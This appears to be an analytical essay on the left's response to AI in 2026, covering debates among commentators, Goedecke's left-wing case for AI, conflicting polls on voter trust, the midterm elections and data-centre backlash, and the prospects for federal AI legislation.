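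Merchant admitted that left-liberals could not take full credit for the public's worry, because AI executives kept announcing they would automate everyone's job. It is therefore hard to say who is winning, since if voters dislike AI because of what its makers say, the left may be benefiting from a mood it did little to create. Merchant is also a poor example of the attitude Kagan-Kans attacks. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he said he would not go so far as to call AI useless, and that few people dispute that it can write code.

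The critic Gita Jackson did defend the dismissive view in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, arguing that predicting the next word remains simple however many billion times a machine does it. By that reasoning, weather forecasting would be simple because it consists of arithmetic. Jackson also pointed out that chatbots often miscounted the letter R in "strawberry", which is a weak test of what they can do.

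Jackson's main argument doesn't depend on any of this. Jackson asks who benefits from a technology, and recalls that Uber and Lyft promised convenience but left many people working longer hours. In *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology w/ Gita Jackson*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, the host jokingly asked why the left hates technology, and Jackson replied by asking whether the host had ever owned a home printer. In the essay, Jackson describes a home printer as a device for consuming its maker's expensive ink. This explains well why people resent a useful machine. But Kagan-Kans had said that readers could hate AI if they liked, because "disliking something and ignoring it are different activities".

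Olivier Jutel, a media scholar at the University of Otago in New Zealand, joined the dispute in July with *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble* (2026), which calls the AI industry "a monstrous waste of money and resources" and says it depends on monopolising human intellectual and creative work. If the whole industry is a waste, the left loses nothing by staying out of it. But a monopoly over human knowledge would be extremely powerful, which gives the left a reason to have a policy for it.

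### A missing programme

Bracy found Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly sided with the critics. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil-rights and consumer groups that campaigns for AI laws in California, so she knows the left has policies, but she thinks it lacks a story. Its campaigners talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while Steve Bannon and religious leaders talk about children, love and what it means to be human. She argues that progressives can't answer them if they have already said the technology is unimportant.

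She reached this view partly at a conference in New Orleans attended by parents, clergy and right-wing influencers. She knew almost none of them but agreed with most of them, and together they wrote a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which combined limits on corporate power with protection of the family. Her view is an organiser's impression, and she offers no survey showing that voters find the right's language more moving. Bannon is eloquent, but his party has not adopted a policy of restraint.

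Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, made a more specific demand in The New York Times, that the left choose between preserving jobs even where machines would be cheaper and letting machines do the work and taxing the proceeds to pay everyone an income. Keeping people in their jobs would preserve their bargaining power and dignity, but it could also end up protecting the groups with the strongest unions. An income for everyone would come closer to the old Marxist hope of leisure. It might also leave people dependent on the billionaires who pay the tax, a bargain that Douthat notes some in Silicon Valley seem almost eager for.

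The left has not yet made this choice. Bernie Sanders's Senate staff proposed a robot tax and a 32-hour week to share the gains from automation, but in his moratorium bill he calls for policies that prevent AI from displacing workers. Douthat doesn't expect a full left-wing programme until AI has changed the economy much more than it has so far.

### Goedecke's left-wing case for AI

In *The left-wing case for AI*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes what a pro-AI left might have said if events had gone differently. He attributes much of the present hostility to bad timing, because ChatGPT arrived just after the cryptocurrency mania of 2022 and technology executives then backed Donald Trump. The point about the executives is weak, since most of the rise in Democrats' concern came before they backed him. In an earlier essay, *Many anti-AI arguments are conservative arguments*, Goedecke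 argued that popular complaints about AI, such as the one about copyright, are the kinds of complaints conservatives used to make.

His best argument concerns disability. People with chronic pain or brain fog use language models to operate their computers with less effort, people with limited sight or movement control them by voice, and some autistic people have them rewrite emails in the style that colleagues expect. The left usually accepts such reasons. Goedecke points out that critics of food-delivery companies often acknowledge how much disabled customers rely on them. He quotes a partly sighted reader who, without computers, would have had to write by hand with his head against the page. The reader wonders what would have happened to him if the left had rejected computers in the 1980s, but also asks whether it is selfish to think only of his own comfort, given the harm that computer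 manufacturing does to other people.

A critic can reply that some of these aids are narrow tools. Automatic captions, another of his examples, need speech recognition, not a system promoted as able to do everything, and even Bender approves of well-defined uses such as spell-checkers. But rewriting an email or explaining a form needs a general language model. Accepting the reply would also leave disabled users waiting for better tools when they could use the present ones.

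Goedecke thinks language models suit patients whose doctors dismiss them, as doctors once did when they treated endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue that lines the womb, as largely psychological. He argues that researchers have often studied these patients' conditions thoroughly, that the patients are motivated enough to check the sources, and that they still have to persuade a doctor to prescribe anything. The need for a prescription protects people who want a new drug, but not those whom a chatbot persuades to stop taking an old one or not to see a doctor at all.

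He makes a similar argument about class. Officials tend to take a complaint seriously if it is calm and formal and mentions the right regulator, and AI can now write such letters for people who never learned the style. This should help them at first, but a formal letter works partly because few people can write one, so it may lose its force once everyone can. The landlord or insurer they are complaining about can also use AI to reply.

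Education is the hardest case for Goedecke, who says AI gives every child a private tutor. He answers worries about its errors with a 2016 study that found mathematical mistakes in 42 per cent of lessons. But a lesson contains many statements, so that figure can't be compared directly with a chatbot's rate of error per answer. In a footnote he guesses that the typical student will learn less, because cheating is so easy, while the most motivated will learn much more. If so, AI would widen the inequality he hopes it will reduce.

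These benefits count against rejecting AI entirely, but hardly at all against a ban on superintelligence or a town's refusal of a data centre. A writer who avoids chatbots does not stop a partly sighted programmer from using them. The left would harm its constituents only if it persuaded schools, clinics or public offices to withdraw tools that those constituents depend on.

### Which party voters trust

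If the left were losing the argument, voters would probably trust Republicans more on AI. Three polls in autumn 2026 gave conflicting results on whether they did.

In a New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led Democrats on AI by 42 to 40 per cent, within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led, with Democrats ahead even on immigration and the economy. Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters, 64 per cent of whom wanted the government to regulate AI. In early October, Navigator Research put Democrats ahead by 32 per cent to 23.

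Much of the disagreement between the polls probably comes from people who had no firm view. In the Navigator survey, 44 per cent trusted neither side or were unsure, compared with 20 per cent on immigration. In the Times/Siena poll, only 18 per cent did not pick a party. To get the Times/Siena result from Navigator's, undecided people would have had to choose Republicans over Democrats by more than two to one. That is a large margin, so differences in the samples or wording must have mattered too. Navigator also asked about "Trump and Republicans", and Trump was unpopular on this subject. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57 per cent thought he had handled AI poorly and 23 per cent thought he had handled it well.

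The polls don't support the claim that the right had captured the issue. They support Merchant's claim only weakly, because a party clearly winning an argument should have done better than 32 per cent.

### The midterms as evidence

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and several of them had campaigned against the AI industry. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat a senator he called "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new data centres and unseated Greg Abbott, the Republican governor. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that anger over data centres had contributed to the victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed them at least partly to anxiety about AI.

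*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer before the vote, was more cautious. It cited an open-ended poll question in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, and another poll in which 3 per cent called AI the country's biggest problem. But campaigns behaved as if the issue mattered. The Democrats' House campaign committee suggested messages about AI and data centres in almost half of the key battleground races, often attacking Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. These messages were about money and favouritism, the structural kind that Bracy thought too dry to move people.

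In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) concedes that AI was almost certainly not what most voters were talking about. But he calls it nonsense to say that the issue was unimportant, because voters connect data centres with high prices and with billionaires who buy influence. He cites an NBC exit poll, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of those polled called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. An industry lobbyist replied that the issue still ranked last of the five the poll asked about.

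The defeats of the industry's candidates are weaker evidence than they look. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections, lost. But many would have lost anyway in such a bad year for the party. By Gage's count, groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry's power also outspent the industry's allies, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

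A Los Angeles race is more informative because both candidates were Democrats, so the national swing against Republicans can't explain the result. Angela Gonzales Torres, a challenger from the left, beat the incumbent, Jimmy Gomez, after repeatedly attacking him for taking money from an AI super PAC. One race isn't enough to establish how much the money mattered.

There is no sign in the election results that refusing to use AI seriously hurt Democrats, whether or not their consultants used it, although they might have won by more with better tools. The results also show that opposing the AI industry did not seriously hurt them. They are much weaker evidence on whether dismissing AI hurts candidates, because the winners did not tell voters that AI was fake.

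### Votes and laws

A party can win votes on AI if enough people dislike the same thing. Data centres are a good target because a socialist, a farmer and a homeowner can all vote against one for different reasons. But a law has to specify what should happen instead, and such a coalition tends to disagree about that.

A strong federal law would also need Republican votes to pass. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House, so they would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can veto any federal law. On Hashim's figures, overriding a veto would take the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim still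 thinks a strong law will pass early in 2027, because Republicans have less reason to fear Trump and he might sign it himself.

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, doubts that the victory will be enough. In a column summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), he recalls that anger at social media after the 2016 election never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation, and that judges and juries did most of the regulating instead. He adds that companies can move a data centre to another state or country. A town that bans one may therefore keep it out without changing how anyone builds or uses AI.

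Even a strong law might not give the left what it wants. Hashim predicts compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. That would please people who fear catastrophe, but it would do little about illustrators' fees or nurses' workloads, and it would leave ownership unchanged. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, warned in July that the focus on data centres could obscure the AI companies' political and financial power.

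Popularity also does not show that a policy will work. Germany's nuclear phase-out was popular and became law, but it set back the climate policy of the party that the anti-nuclear movement had founded.
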